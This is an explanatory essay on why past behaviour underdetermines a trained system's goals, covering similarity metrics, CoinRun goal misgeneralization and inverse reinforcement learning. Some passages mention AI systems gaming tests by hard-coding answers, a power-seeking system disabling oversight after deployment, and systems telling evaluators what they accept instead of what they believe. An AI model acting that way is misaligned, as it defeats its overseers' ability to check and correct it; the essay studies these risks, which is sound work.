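# Underdetermination in goal attribution and similarity-based prediction

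## Predicting what a system will do in a new situation

People who build, buy or regulate trained systems often have to predict how a system will behave in situations where nobody has observed it. A trained system is a program that gets its behaviour from a learning process, such as trial and error with rewards, so its makers usually cannot predict what it will do by reading the code. They do have a record of the situations the system has faced and what it did in each. Two common ways to forecast from this record are to find past situations that resemble the new one and expect similar behaviour, or to ask what the system seems to be trying to achieve and expect it to do whatever would achieve that.

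Similarity-based prediction means predicting behaviour in a new situation from behaviour in the recorded situations most like it. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, by the economist Charles Manski (1992), describes a simple statistical version, which estimates an outcome at a point with no exact observation by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases. "Nearby" requires a similarity metric, a rule that says how alike two situations are, including which features count and how much. In easy cases, people choose a metric without noticing. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, gives a harder case, in which a network has learned to recognise forks from examples with three, four or five tines, and someone shows it a fork with six. The new fork is within the range of the training examples in material, overall shape, lighting and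 viewing angle, but outside it in number of tines. Whether it counts as similar to the old forks depends on how much weight the metric gives to the number of tines.

Goal attribution means predicting behaviour by supposing that the system acts to bring about some outcome. People do this with each other and with animals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Even if the bear thinks nothing of the kind, this description helps an observer anticipate what bears will do as the climate warms. The method is attractive because it yields a forecast even when nothing in the record closely matches the new situation.

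### Why anyone attributes goals

Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The first uses the minimax algorithm. It reads the rules and the board, searches the possible lines of play to the end, assumes that the opponent will always make the most damaging reply, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The second does no searching and looks up its move in a table that covers every board. If the table contains the moves that minimax would choose, the two programs play exactly the same games.

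If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays optimally. The table player keeps making the moves that were good for getting three in a row, so it loses to almost anyone.

Similarity-based prediction would have worked for the table player, which makes the familiar move on a familiar board. It fails for the minimax player, whereas assuming that the player is trying to win gives the right prediction. But the two players' records from the old games are identical, so an observer who had only those records could not know which prediction to trust. In Shah's view, the purpose of calling a system goal-directed is to make a prediction about how it will behave in new situations.

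"Win the game" and "get three in a row" both fit every game played under the old rules, but they lead to different predictions once the rules change. A reader of the comparison knows that the minimax player pursues the win because Shah has explained how the program works. An observer with only the game records would still have to choose between the two goals, even after rightly deciding to attribute some goal to the player.

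Shah added in 2018 that existing AI systems were particularly bad at generalising to new situations, in which case attributing goals to them would have done little to predict their behaviour there. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, one kind of object at a time, and then put them in mazes containing two objects. The training did not determine which object an agent should prefer. Brown and Young then fitted a single score to each object for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The study covered only toy mazes and one type of network, but its agents still behaved fairly consistently outside their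 training.

The stakes are higher when the observed behaviour is already troubling. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by gaming the test, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers. A system might do this because it wants high scores, because it has picked up a set of habits that were rewarded in training, or because it wants long-term power and needs good scores to be deployed. All of these motives can produce the same behaviour in training. After deployment, a system seeking power might try to disable oversight, while a system driven by habits would be unlikely to pursue such an unprecedented strategy competently.

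### The coin and the exit

This difficulty arises when features that always occurred together in the record no longer do, or when new features appear. A fork under slightly different light is also new, but almost any way of judging similarity will handle it.

In the smallest example, an agent can go left or right, and each episode contains a coin and an exit. In every recorded episode the coin and the exit are on the same side, half the time on the left and half on the right, and the agent goes to that side. In the new situation the coin is on the right and the exit is on the left, and the task is to predict which way the agent will go.

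Someone who predicts by similarity has to decide which past episodes the new one resembles. The coin is where it was in episodes when the agent went right, and the exit is where it was in episodes when the agent went left. The prediction is therefore right if being near the coin is the relevant feature, and left if being near the exit is. Someone who attributes a goal has the same problem. The agent will go right if its goal is to get the coin and left if its goal is to reach the exit. Both are candidate goals, meaning goals whose pursuit would have produced the behaviour observed so far.

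The example simplifies a real experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

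The real record also fitted "go right" and "go to the tall wall", and Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before settling on the first. In the small example, the alternation between left and right rules out "always go right", so only the coin and the exit remain as possible goals.

### Gaps that more data would close, and gaps that it would not

The forecaster faces what philosophers of science call underdetermination, in which the evidence fits several hypotheses that disagree about cases not yet observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the idea with a shopping trip. If you spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, I can tell that you did not buy six oranges, but not whether you bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Evidence that leaves a choice underdetermined can still exclude other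 hypotheses. The record of the coin and the exit rules out "avoid the coin" and "always go left" as firmly as the $10 total rules out six oranges, but it does not help us choose between the hypotheses that remain.

A bigger record would not obviously help, and whether it would depends on what is missing. Suppose the agent is a little clumsy, and in twenty recorded episodes it reached the side with the coin and the exit eighteen times. Is its true success rate nearer 85% or 95%? Twenty episodes are too few to say, and a few thousand more of the same kind would settle it. But no number of them would reveal whether the agent was after the coin or the exit. If the agent is equally clumsy in pursuit of either, the two hypotheses give each recorded episode the same probability, so every episode multiplies the odds between them by one. After $n$ episodes,

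$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{exit}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{exit})}\times 1^{n},$$

and an observer who began at evens is still at evens after a million.

Manski calls the two kinds of gap statistical problems, which come from having a small sample, and identification problems, which would remain even with an unlimited sample. In his account, larger samples sharpen the inferences a researcher can already make but do not permit new kinds of inference. His later paper, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), explicitly connects identification with underdetermination in philosophy and quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that two conflicting hypotheses can both account for all the known phenomena.

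Averaging nearby cases shows why the distinction matters. If observations can fall arbitrarily close to the point of interest, the researcher can shrink the neighbourhood as data accumulate. The average then converges on the right answer, provided that the outcome varies smoothly and the neighbourhood does not shrink too fast. The choice of distance measure matters little in the long run, as long as it is sensible. If no observation ever falls within some distance of the point, shrinking the neighbourhood eventually leaves nothing to average. This happens for the episode with the coin on the right and the exit on the left. The coin and the exit are always on the same side in the recorded episodes, so nobody can use those episodes to see what changes when the coin moves and the exit stays fixed.

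Manski concludes that when models make the same predictions wherever there are data and different predictions elsewhere, the existing data cannot show which of them is wrong elsewhere. The researcher can judge which model is more plausible, or collect observations where their predictions differ.

CoinRun shows this from the learner's side. The game generates its levels automatically, and they vary so much that an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so this variety did not separate the two. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became far more likely to pursue it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could handle coins placed anywhere. Sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze game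 where the target was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept using location as a guide until the region in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

Systems with the same perfect record can behave differently in new situations in practice, not just in theory. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on simple artificial tasks where more than one rule gives perfect accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, different models followed different rules.

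Knowing a system's goal for certain may not be enough to predict what it will do, because its choice also depends on what effects it expects its actions to have. Bellot and colleagues give a medical example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments and is known to want a good outcome for the patient. They describe two models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are related. Both models make the same predictions about everything observable in the original setting, but they differ when patients also receive a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds 20% of the time and the second 80%; under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose. The same paper proves a condition under which an observer can rule out at least one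 action in a changed setting like this, and the condition can in principle be computed from observed behaviour. Observed behaviour can therefore sometimes narrow the prediction without settling it, though in the medical example it rules out neither treatment.

The gap can remain even when training is careful. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers a system trained to answer questions, some of them about things its trainers cannot observe. The trainers want it to report what it believes. A system that instead gives whatever answer its human evaluators would mark as true can earn the same feedback throughout training, even if that feedback never contains an error. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy which relies on feedback and depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, though such training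 may still produce one. As with the coin and the exit, the same feedback can fit both "report your beliefs" and "say what the evaluators will accept", and marking more answers of the same kind will not distinguish them.

The forecaster watching the agent with the coin on its right and the exit on its left therefore needs more than a longer record. It is unclear whether either method supplies what is missing, or whether they are two distinct methods. "Near the coin" and "get the coin" send the agent in the same direction, as do "near the exit" and "reach the exit", so a similarity metric and a goal may be one description of the agent at two levels of abstraction.

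## Choosing a similarity metric

To predict the agent's move by similarity when the coin is on the right and the exit is on the left, a forecaster needs a metric for comparing the new episode with recorded ones. In *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of his 1972 essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argues that there is no similarity to measure until somebody has decided which features count and how heavily.

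### Similar in what respect?

One of Goodman's seven complaints is about prediction. Goodman thinks it is perfectly safe to assume that the future will be like the past, though people often treat this as a risky assumption that science cannot do without. The future is bound to be like the past in some way, but nobody knows in which way.

He illustrates this with a graph of two properties of a material, say its pressure and volume, where the measurements so far fall on a straight line. A next measurement on that line would resemble the earlier ones because they all lie on it. But one can also draw a wavy curve through the same points, and a next measurement on that curve would have the curve in common with them. Whatever the next measurement is, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones.

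Likewise, the agent has always gone to both the coin and the exit, so its next move will resemble its past moves whether it goes to the coin or to the exit.

Goodman argues that which features matter depends on who is comparing and why, so counting only the important ones does not settle how similar two things are. A passer-by at an airport check-in desk may notice the shape, size and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about where it is going. He also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, and one of water dyed bright red with vegetable dye. The first two seem most alike because both are clear, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

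Similarity could be relative and still be useful. Motion is relative, and physicists complete the statement that something moves by naming a frame of reference. But Goodman thinks similarity is worse off, because naming the respect in which two things are similar makes the word "similar" redundant. "Similar in having the coin on the right" means only that both have the coin on the right. On this view, someone who predicts "right" because the coin was on the right in certain earlier episodes is relying on the claim that the agent's direction depends on the coin, not on the similarity of the episodes.

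### The ugly duckling theorem

Measuring similarity by the number of shared features, with every feature counted equally, does not avoid the need to choose, because every pair of situations then comes out equally similar. Satosi Watanabe, a theoretical physicist, showed this in the 1960s and called it the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes an ugly duckling and a swan as similar as two swans.

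The proof treats a property as the set of things that have it. With $n$ things, there are $2^n$ possible sets, because each thing can be in a set or out of it. A set that contains two given things can include or exclude each of the other $n-2$, so $2^{n-2}$ sets contain both. This number is the same for every pair of different things.

Three things can form eight sets, and any two of the things appear together in exactly two of them. In the coin and exit example, the three things are a recorded episode with both objects on the right, a recorded episode with both on the left, and the new episode. All eight sets of these episodes have ordinary descriptions.

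| Property | Both on the right | Both on the left | New episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a coin | yes | yes | yes |
| Coin and exit on the same side | yes | yes | no |
| Coin on the right | yes | no | yes |
| Exit on the left | no | yes | yes |
| Exit on the right | yes | no | no |
| Coin on the left | no | yes | no |
| Coin and exit on opposite sides | no | no | yes |
| Has no coin | no | no | no |

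The new episode shares "has a coin" and "coin on the right" with the right-hand episode, and "has a coin" and "exit on the left" with the left-hand episode. A forecaster who counts shared properties therefore gets a tie at two each.

The tie does not come from having so few episodes. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance as the number of properties two things share divided by the number that at least one of them has. Each thing in a pair has $2^{n-2}$ properties that the other lacks, so the degree of resemblance is

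$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}}=\frac13$$

for every pair, however large $n$ is. Philosophers often state the difficulty in terms of infinity: any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so counting is hopeless. That makes it tempting to look for a solution in a better treatment of infinity. As Blumson points out, the problem is already there in the finite case. He also proves the theorem for descriptions, using only the assumption that we can combine descriptions with "and", "or" and "not", so rejecting the idea that properties are sets does not avoid it either. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later offered a more general theorem that also covers "grue", the invented colour in Goodman's best-known puzzle.

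### Fewer properties, or weighted ones

The natural objection is that most of these sets are not real properties. "Red or not square" looks like a logical trick, and perhaps we should count only a sparse stock of genuine properties. Blumson takes this objection seriously and finds it surprisingly hard to make the stock sparse in the right way.

If we exclude properties that nothing has, such as being faster than light, we remove nothing that any two actual things share, so the answer is still one third. If we instead keep only complete descriptions, which settle everything about a thing, then each thing has exactly one property, no two things share any, and every resemblance is zero. We could also keep only the few properties that physics treats as fundamental, such as mass and charge, but ordinary objects don't usually resemble each other in those respects, and two episodes of a video game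 certainly don't.

The philosopher David Armstrong held a more moderate view, which allows "red and square" as a property if something is both, but does not allow "not red" or "red or square". Blumson, following an earlier argument by John Bacon, shows that this view also fails. Suppose a thing is red and square, and both are genuine properties. Then "red and square" is a genuine property too. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and square", which joins two genuine properties with "or". Armstrong's rule forbids that unless the two are the same, so "red" must be the same property as "red and square". The same reasoning applies to "square", so red and square are one property. On this view, nothing can have more than one property, so different things again have nothing in common.

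Blumson doesn't claim to have refuted every sparse theory. He proposes keeping all the properties but weighting their contributions to resemblance instead of counting them equally. Any sparse theory is then a special case in which the genuine properties have weight one and the rest have weight zero. Philosophers disagree about what the weights represent. For Goodman they would be degrees of importance to someone, while David Lewis thought some properties are objectively more natural than others.

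Without settling that dispute, Blumson argues that logic puts some limits on the weights. A more specific property should weigh at least as much as a less specific one that it implies, so "red and square" weighs at least as much as "red". His conditions also allow "red or orange" to weigh more than "yellow or purple", even when the four colours weigh the same individually, because red and orange things look alike.

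These conditions are reasonable, but they do not break the tie in the table. Breaking it would require giving "coin on the right" and "exit on the left" different weights, and the conditions treat the two alike because neither implies the other. Any reason to give one more weight has to come from outside logic.

### What a comparison brings out

People understand each other when they talk about similarity, which would be odd if it were as empty as Goodman suggests. Psychologists also find that different people's ratings of how similar things are agree fairly well. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that similarity shifts with context but argue that it does so in an orderly way. On their account, the act of comparing two things helps determine the respects in which people compare them.

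In one experiment, 24 students listed what pairs of drawings had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous, such as one with three clear prongs and a bump at the end that might have been a fourth prong or part of the base. Students tended to describe it as having three prongs when it appeared next to a three-pronged drawing, and four when it appeared next to a four-pronged one. On average, 15.75 students described an ambiguous drawing in line with its neighbour and 4.86 described it the other way. When the features were clear, students instead mainly mentioned those that set the drawings apart.

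Similarity judgments also depend on the set of alternatives. Medin and colleagues cite a study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who asked people during the Cold War which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Including Poland drew attention to the division between communist and non-communist countries, while including Norway drew attention to geography. In an experiment by Medin and colleagues, students rated the similarity of black and white at 2.2 out of 9 when they saw only that pair, and at 4.0 when they also compared black with red.

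Medin and colleagues have a second answer to Goodman, which I find the stronger defence of the word "similar". Judgements of similarity usually combine many features by some rule, and naming the features does not specify the rule, so "similar" is not just shorthand for one shared property. Someone who finds an unfamiliar snake more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake has reason to be careful, even before working out which feature makes a snake dangerous.

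These findings help explain how people choose a metric, but the forecaster needs to know which metric suits the agent. Comparing the new episode with a right-hand one draws attention to the coin, comparing it with a left-hand one draws attention to the exit, and the two comparisons lead to opposite forecasts. The experiments also give no reason to think that the features people notice are the ones that guide an artificial agent's behaviour.

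### Two metrics for the coin and the exit

Blumson's *Two Conceptions of Similarity* contrasts counting shared properties with treating dissimilarity as a distance, so that similar things lie close together in some space. Statistical methods often use distance, but someone has to choose the space's axes and scales. Even for musical pitch, which seems to have only one dimension, it is unclear how to measure similarity. Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the D beside it or the C an octave above.

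For the agent, write $c$ for the position of the coin and $e$ for the position of the exit, with $+1$ for right and $-1$ for left. Write the agent's move $y$ in the same way. A common choice of kernel, meaning a function that gives each pair of situations a number for their similarity, is

$$s=\exp\!\left(-w_c(\Delta c)^2-w_e(\Delta e)^2\right).$$

Here $\Delta c$ and $\Delta e$ are the differences between the two episodes in the position of the coin and the exit, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_e$ set how much each difference matters. Identical episodes have similarity 1, and the number shrinks towards zero as they differ more. The forecast is the average of the past moves, in which each move counts in proportion to the similarity of its episode to the new one:

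$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,y_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

A forecast near $+1$ means right and a forecast near $-1$ means left.

Now take two metrics. One gives the coin a weight of 1 and the exit a weight of 0.1, and the other swaps the weights. An object on the opposite side contributes a squared difference of 4. Under the metric that favours the coin, the new episode differs from the right-hand episodes only in the exit, so its similarity to each of them is $e^{-0.4}\approx0.6703$. It differs from the left-hand episodes only in the coin, so its similarity to each of those is $e^{-4}\approx0.0183$. There are equally many of both kinds, and the forecast is

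$$\frac{0.6703-0.0183}{0.6703+0.0183}\approx+0.947.$$

Swapping the weights swaps the two similarities, and the forecast becomes $-0.947$. Yet both metrics do equally well on the record:

| Episode | Weights (1, 0.1) | Weights (0.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the right (recorded) | +0.976 | +0.976 |
| Both on the left (recorded) | −0.976 | −0.976 |
| Coin right, exit left (new) | +0.947 | −0.947 |

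A little algebra explains why. In the recorded episodes the coin and the exit always change sides together, so only the sum of the weights matters. In the new episode the two pull in opposite directions, so only the difference matters. With equal numbers of left-hand and right-hand episodes, the forecasts are

$$\hat y_{\text{recorded}}=\pm\tanh\!\big(2(w_c+w_e)\big),\qquad \hat y_{\text{new}}=\tanh\!\big(2(w_c-w_e)\big),$$

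where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that rises from $-1$ to $+1$. If the weights add up to 1.1, as they do here, the new forecast can be anything from $-0.976$ to $+0.976$, depending on how we divide the 1.1. All of those metrics give identical forecasts for every recorded episode, however many there are.

Whether equal weights give a noncommittal forecast depends on how we list the features. If the coin and the exit get equal weight, the forecast is exactly zero. But suppose a sign always hangs above the exit, and we list it as a separate feature. If the coin, the exit and the sign each get a weight of 0.5, the forecast for the new episode is about $-0.76$, a fairly confident "left", even though nothing about the agent has changed.

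### Learning the metric from the record

Goodman suggests that although similarity cannot guide our predictions, our practice of prediction might set standards for similarity. A forecaster could apply this idea by choosing whichever metric would have predicted best so far.

*Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) works out what happens when people do this. In its model, people predict an outcome from similar past cases (first-order induction) and use the same cases to learn what should count as similar (second-order induction). The paper uses the formulas above for the kernel and the average, extended to any number of variables. The model has some psychological support, since experiments on classification have found that people learn to attend to the features that improve their performance.

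To score a set of weights, Argenziano and Gilboa leave out each recorded case in turn, predict it from the others, and average the squared errors. They then add a fixed cost for every variable with a weight above zero, because each one takes effort to observe and remember:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat y_i-y_i)^2+\gamma\,k(w),$$

where $k(w)$ is the number of variables in use and $\gamma$ is the cost of each. Lower scores are better. A weight may be infinite, in which case only exact matches on that variable count. Sometimes no set of weights is strictly best, because the error keeps falling as a weight grows but jumps up when the weight becomes infinite. The results therefore concern weights whose score comes within a small margin of the lowest possible.

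Argenziano and Gilboa show that forecasters are likely to nearly agree when the number of variables is fixed and the number of observations grows. They assume that the outcome is a continuous function of the variables, and that observations arrive independently and can fall anywhere in the range of possible situations. With enough observations and a small enough penalty for each variable a metric uses, all the near-best metrics will very likely use exactly the variables that affect the outcome. Their weights may differ, but all will be large, so every forecaster will rely on cases very close to the new one. Because the function is continuous, their forecasts will then be nearly the same. In this way, people can independently conclude that the boiling point of water depends on air pressure and not on who measures it.

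The forecaster watching the agent can't count on the same convergence, even with only two variables and as many observations as we like. The result assumes that observations cover the whole domain, and here they don't. In the proof, Argenziano and Gilboa divide the space of situations into small cubes and wait until every cube contains at least two observations, so that each case has a close neighbour when they leave it out. The record of the coin and the exit fills only two corners of a square, and the new episode is in one of the empty corners.

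Running the procedure on twenty recorded episodes, ten on each side, shows the failure. A metric that uses only the coin and requires an exact match predicts every episode perfectly from the others, so its score is $\gamma$, the penalty for one variable. A metric that uses only the exit gets the same score. A metric that uses both scores at least $2\gamma$, and one that uses neither has an error of about 1.11. So for any $\gamma$ below 1.11, the coin-only and exit-only metrics are tied for best. In the new episode they forecast $+1$ and $-1$, which are more extreme than the forecasts of the metrics in the table.

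If a metric required an exact match on both the coin and the exit, no episode in the record would count as similar to the new one, and the formula would return an arbitrary default value. That seems to me the most sensible response to the new episode, since it amounts to having no forecast. But this metric scores worse than one that uses a single variable, because the scoring rule penalizes extra variables and the second one doesn't improve predictions on the record.

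A single episode with the coin and the exit on opposite sides would break the tie. If the agent went right in it, the error of the metric that uses only the exit would rise from zero to about 0.21, while the metric that uses only the coin would still fit perfectly. Argenziano and Gilboa describe experiments as the gold standard partly because researchers can choose which situations to observe and so separate competing theories.

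### Many variables and few cases

Disagreement can also arise when the record has no built-in gap. Argenziano and Gilboa's second result reverses the conditions of the first, with very many variables relative to observations and no underlying function to discover. There are then very likely to be two near-best metrics that use different sets of variables, and no near-best metric that uses both sets.

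The proof relies on coincidence. If you measure enough unrelated variables, eventually two of them will each happen to track the outcome closely across all the recorded cases. Either one alone gives an almost perfect fit. Using both barely improves the fit and adds a penalty of $\gamma$, so nobody who minimises the score will do it. The coin and the exit are also two predictors that each fit the recorded cases, but they do so because whoever designed the episodes put them together, not by coincidence.

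This kind of prediction is limited in how easily it can fit noise, because it can use the variables only to select past cases with the right outcome, not to predict an outcome directly. If the record consists of two cases with outcomes 0 and 1, the procedure has to predict each from the other, and the mean squared error is 1 no matter how many variables we add. The result therefore requires a reasonably large number of observations first, and then a far larger number of variables.

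Argenziano and Gilboa give the example of predicting whether a revolution will succeed. There have been few revolutions, nobody can run more as experiments, and historians can always suggest another military, economic or social factor. Two experts may therefore study the same history and disagree about which past revolutions the next one resembles. Someone predicting the behaviour of a complicated trained system from a modest number of tests may be in a similar position. An image or a long conversation has a great many features, and some of them will correlate with the system's behaviour in those tests by chance.

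Even when a best metric exists and is unique, finding it can be very hard. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that deciding whether any set of weights achieves a given score is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their proof starts from another NP-complete problem, deciding whether $k$ groups chosen from an overlapping collection can together include everyone. They turn each group into a variable and each person into a pair of identical cases with outcome 1, then add two cases that belong to no group and have outcome 0. To predict well, a metric has to distinguish every person from the cases that belong to no group, so it must use variables whose groups together include everyone. A fast method for finding good metrics would therefore also solve the group problem quickly.

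The problem is hard because of the fixed penalty for each variable, and Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that the result may not hold if the penalty grows smoothly from zero as a variable's weight increases. The result also concerns the worst case, so a forecaster may often find a good metric in practice. Forty candidate features have about a trillion subsets, too many for a person to check. In the example with the coin and the exit, the forecaster can check all four subsets but is still left with the same tie.

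## Choosing among the goals that fit past behaviour

A forecaster can ask what the agent wants instead of relying on similarity. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, treats this as a mathematical problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a goal written as a number for each state or action, and searches for behaviour that produces as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment. It described the set of all reward functions, usually a very large set, that would make a given pattern of behaviour the best one.

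The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning with a self-driving car. Nobody can write down exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but human drivers act on such judgements, and a program might recover them from recordings of their driving. It hardly matters whether the recovered reward matches the drivers' real motives if the aim is only to copy good driving, but Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a match is very important for understanding what the drivers want.

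### When a reward explains behaviour

The mathematics needs a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of where each action leads from each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent discounts the future, so a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the reward depends only on the state, it is a list $R$ with one number per state. To save notation, write $a_1$ for whatever the agent does in each state. Ng and Russell proved that the observed policy is optimal under $R$ exactly when, for every alternative action $a$,

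$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0.$$

Here $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ equals $R+\gamma P_{a_1}R+\gamma^2P_{a_1}^2R+\dots$, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps following its policy. Multiplying by $P_{a_1}-P_a$ gives the difference between the discounted reward the agent can expect after its usual action and after the alternative. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy, in any state, would increase the agent's expected discounted reward.

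If all the rewards are zero, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds for every policy. The agent gains nothing from any action, so it has no reason to prefer another action to the one it took. Any other constant reward has the same effect.

An observer could exclude these empty explanations by requiring the usual action to be strictly better than the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if any reward function passes this test, infinitely many do, even if all multiples of a reward function count as one. If the usual action is strictly better everywhere, it remains better after a small enough change to any of the rewards.

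In the recorded episodes with the coin and the exit, the agent could go to a place with both objects or a place with neither. If the episode ends when the agent arrives, the condition requires only that the reward at a place with both be at least as large as the reward at a place with neither. In the new episode, one side has only the coin and the other has only the exit. The condition does not restrict the rewards at those two places.

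Suppose instead that the rewards add up, with $a$ for the coin, $b$ for the exit and zero for an empty place. The record then fits any rewards with $a+b\ge0$, but the prediction depends on whether $a-b$ is positive. Similarly, the record depended on the sum of the weights in the similarity metric, and the new forecast depended on their difference. Rewards can also be negative. An agent that gets 3 for the exit and $-1$ for the coin would have behaved the same way, so the record doesn't even show that the agent likes the coin.

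To pick out a single answer, Ng and Russell favoured rewards that make the usual action much better than the next best one, and they penalised large rewards, which pushes most rewards to zero. Here the penalty would set the rewards for "coin only" and "exit only" to zero, because making them larger would not improve the fit to any recorded episode. The inferred agent would then be indifferent between the two in the new situation, but this indifference comes from the penalty and isn't evidence about the real agent.

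### Differences that never matter

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to rewrite a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. It is known as potential-based shaping. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with zero for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

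$$R'=R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Suppose the exit is one step from the start, and the coin is two steps away through a doorway. The agent gets 5 for reaching the exit and 10 for reaching the coin, and $\gamma=0.9$. Reaching the coin is worth $0.9\times10=9$, so the agent prefers it. Now suppose the start has a potential of 2 and the doorway has a potential of 10.

| Move | $R$ | Calculation | $R'$ |
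|---|---|---|---|
| Start to doorway | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 | 7 |
| Doorway to coin | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 | 0 |
| Start to exit | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 | 3 |

Under $R'$, the route through the doorway is worth 7 and the exit 3, so the agent still goes for the coin, by the same margin of 4. Both totals have fallen by 2, which is the potential of the starting state. Yet someone who inferred $R'$ might conclude that the agent likes doorways and has no interest in coins.

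The same holds for any choice of potentials. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. Every route from that state loses this same amount, so the routes stay in the same order. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes of this kind guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

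Two later papers describe the same freedom for agents that give up some reward to keep their choices varied. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that even perfect knowledge of such an agent's policy gives no direct information about the value it assigns to each state. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for any choice of those values, exactly one reward function agrees with them and makes the observed policy optimal.

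### Differences that matter when the environment changes

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) judge ambiguity by how the reward function will be used. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy in the environment where the agent will act, an observer who only wants that policy can use any of them. They often do lead to the same best policy when the environment stays the same.

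Occasional mistakes can make an agent's reward easier to infer. A common assumption is that an agent chooses better actions more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. The frequency of its mistakes then indicates the size of that difference. Suppose the clumsy agent that reached the correct side in 18 of 20 episodes has a true success rate of 90%. Its odds are 9 to 1, and since $\ln 9\approx2.2$, the rewards for the coin and the exit must add up to about 2.2, in units that depend on how noisy the agent is. If the whole 2.2 belongs to the coin, the agent will go right in 90% of new episodes. If it all belongs to the exit, the figure is 10%, and an even split gives 50%. Skalse and colleagues prove that agents of this noisy kind leave only two sorts of ambiguity in the reward, potential-based shaping and a transformation they call $S'$-redistribution.

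$S'$-redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. It also allows any reward for a move that cannot happen in the original environment. Suppose someone builds a wall behind the doorway, so that going through it now leads to a dead end, a move that was impossible before. The original reward function gives 0 for this move, and the shaped one gives $0+0-10=-10$. A third function, $R''$, agrees with $R'$ on every move that used to be possible but gives 0 for the dead end.

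| | $R$ | $R'$ | $R''$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doorway, coin reachable | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| To the exit | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Through the doorway, coin blocked | 0 | −2 | 7 |

Under all three reward functions, the agent goes through the doorway while it can reach the coin. Once the wall is up, it goes to the exit under $R$ and $R'$, because shaping preserves the best policy even when the environment changes. Under $R''$ it still goes through the doorway and into the dead end. No amount of data from the original environment could have shown whether $R'$ or $R''$ was correct.

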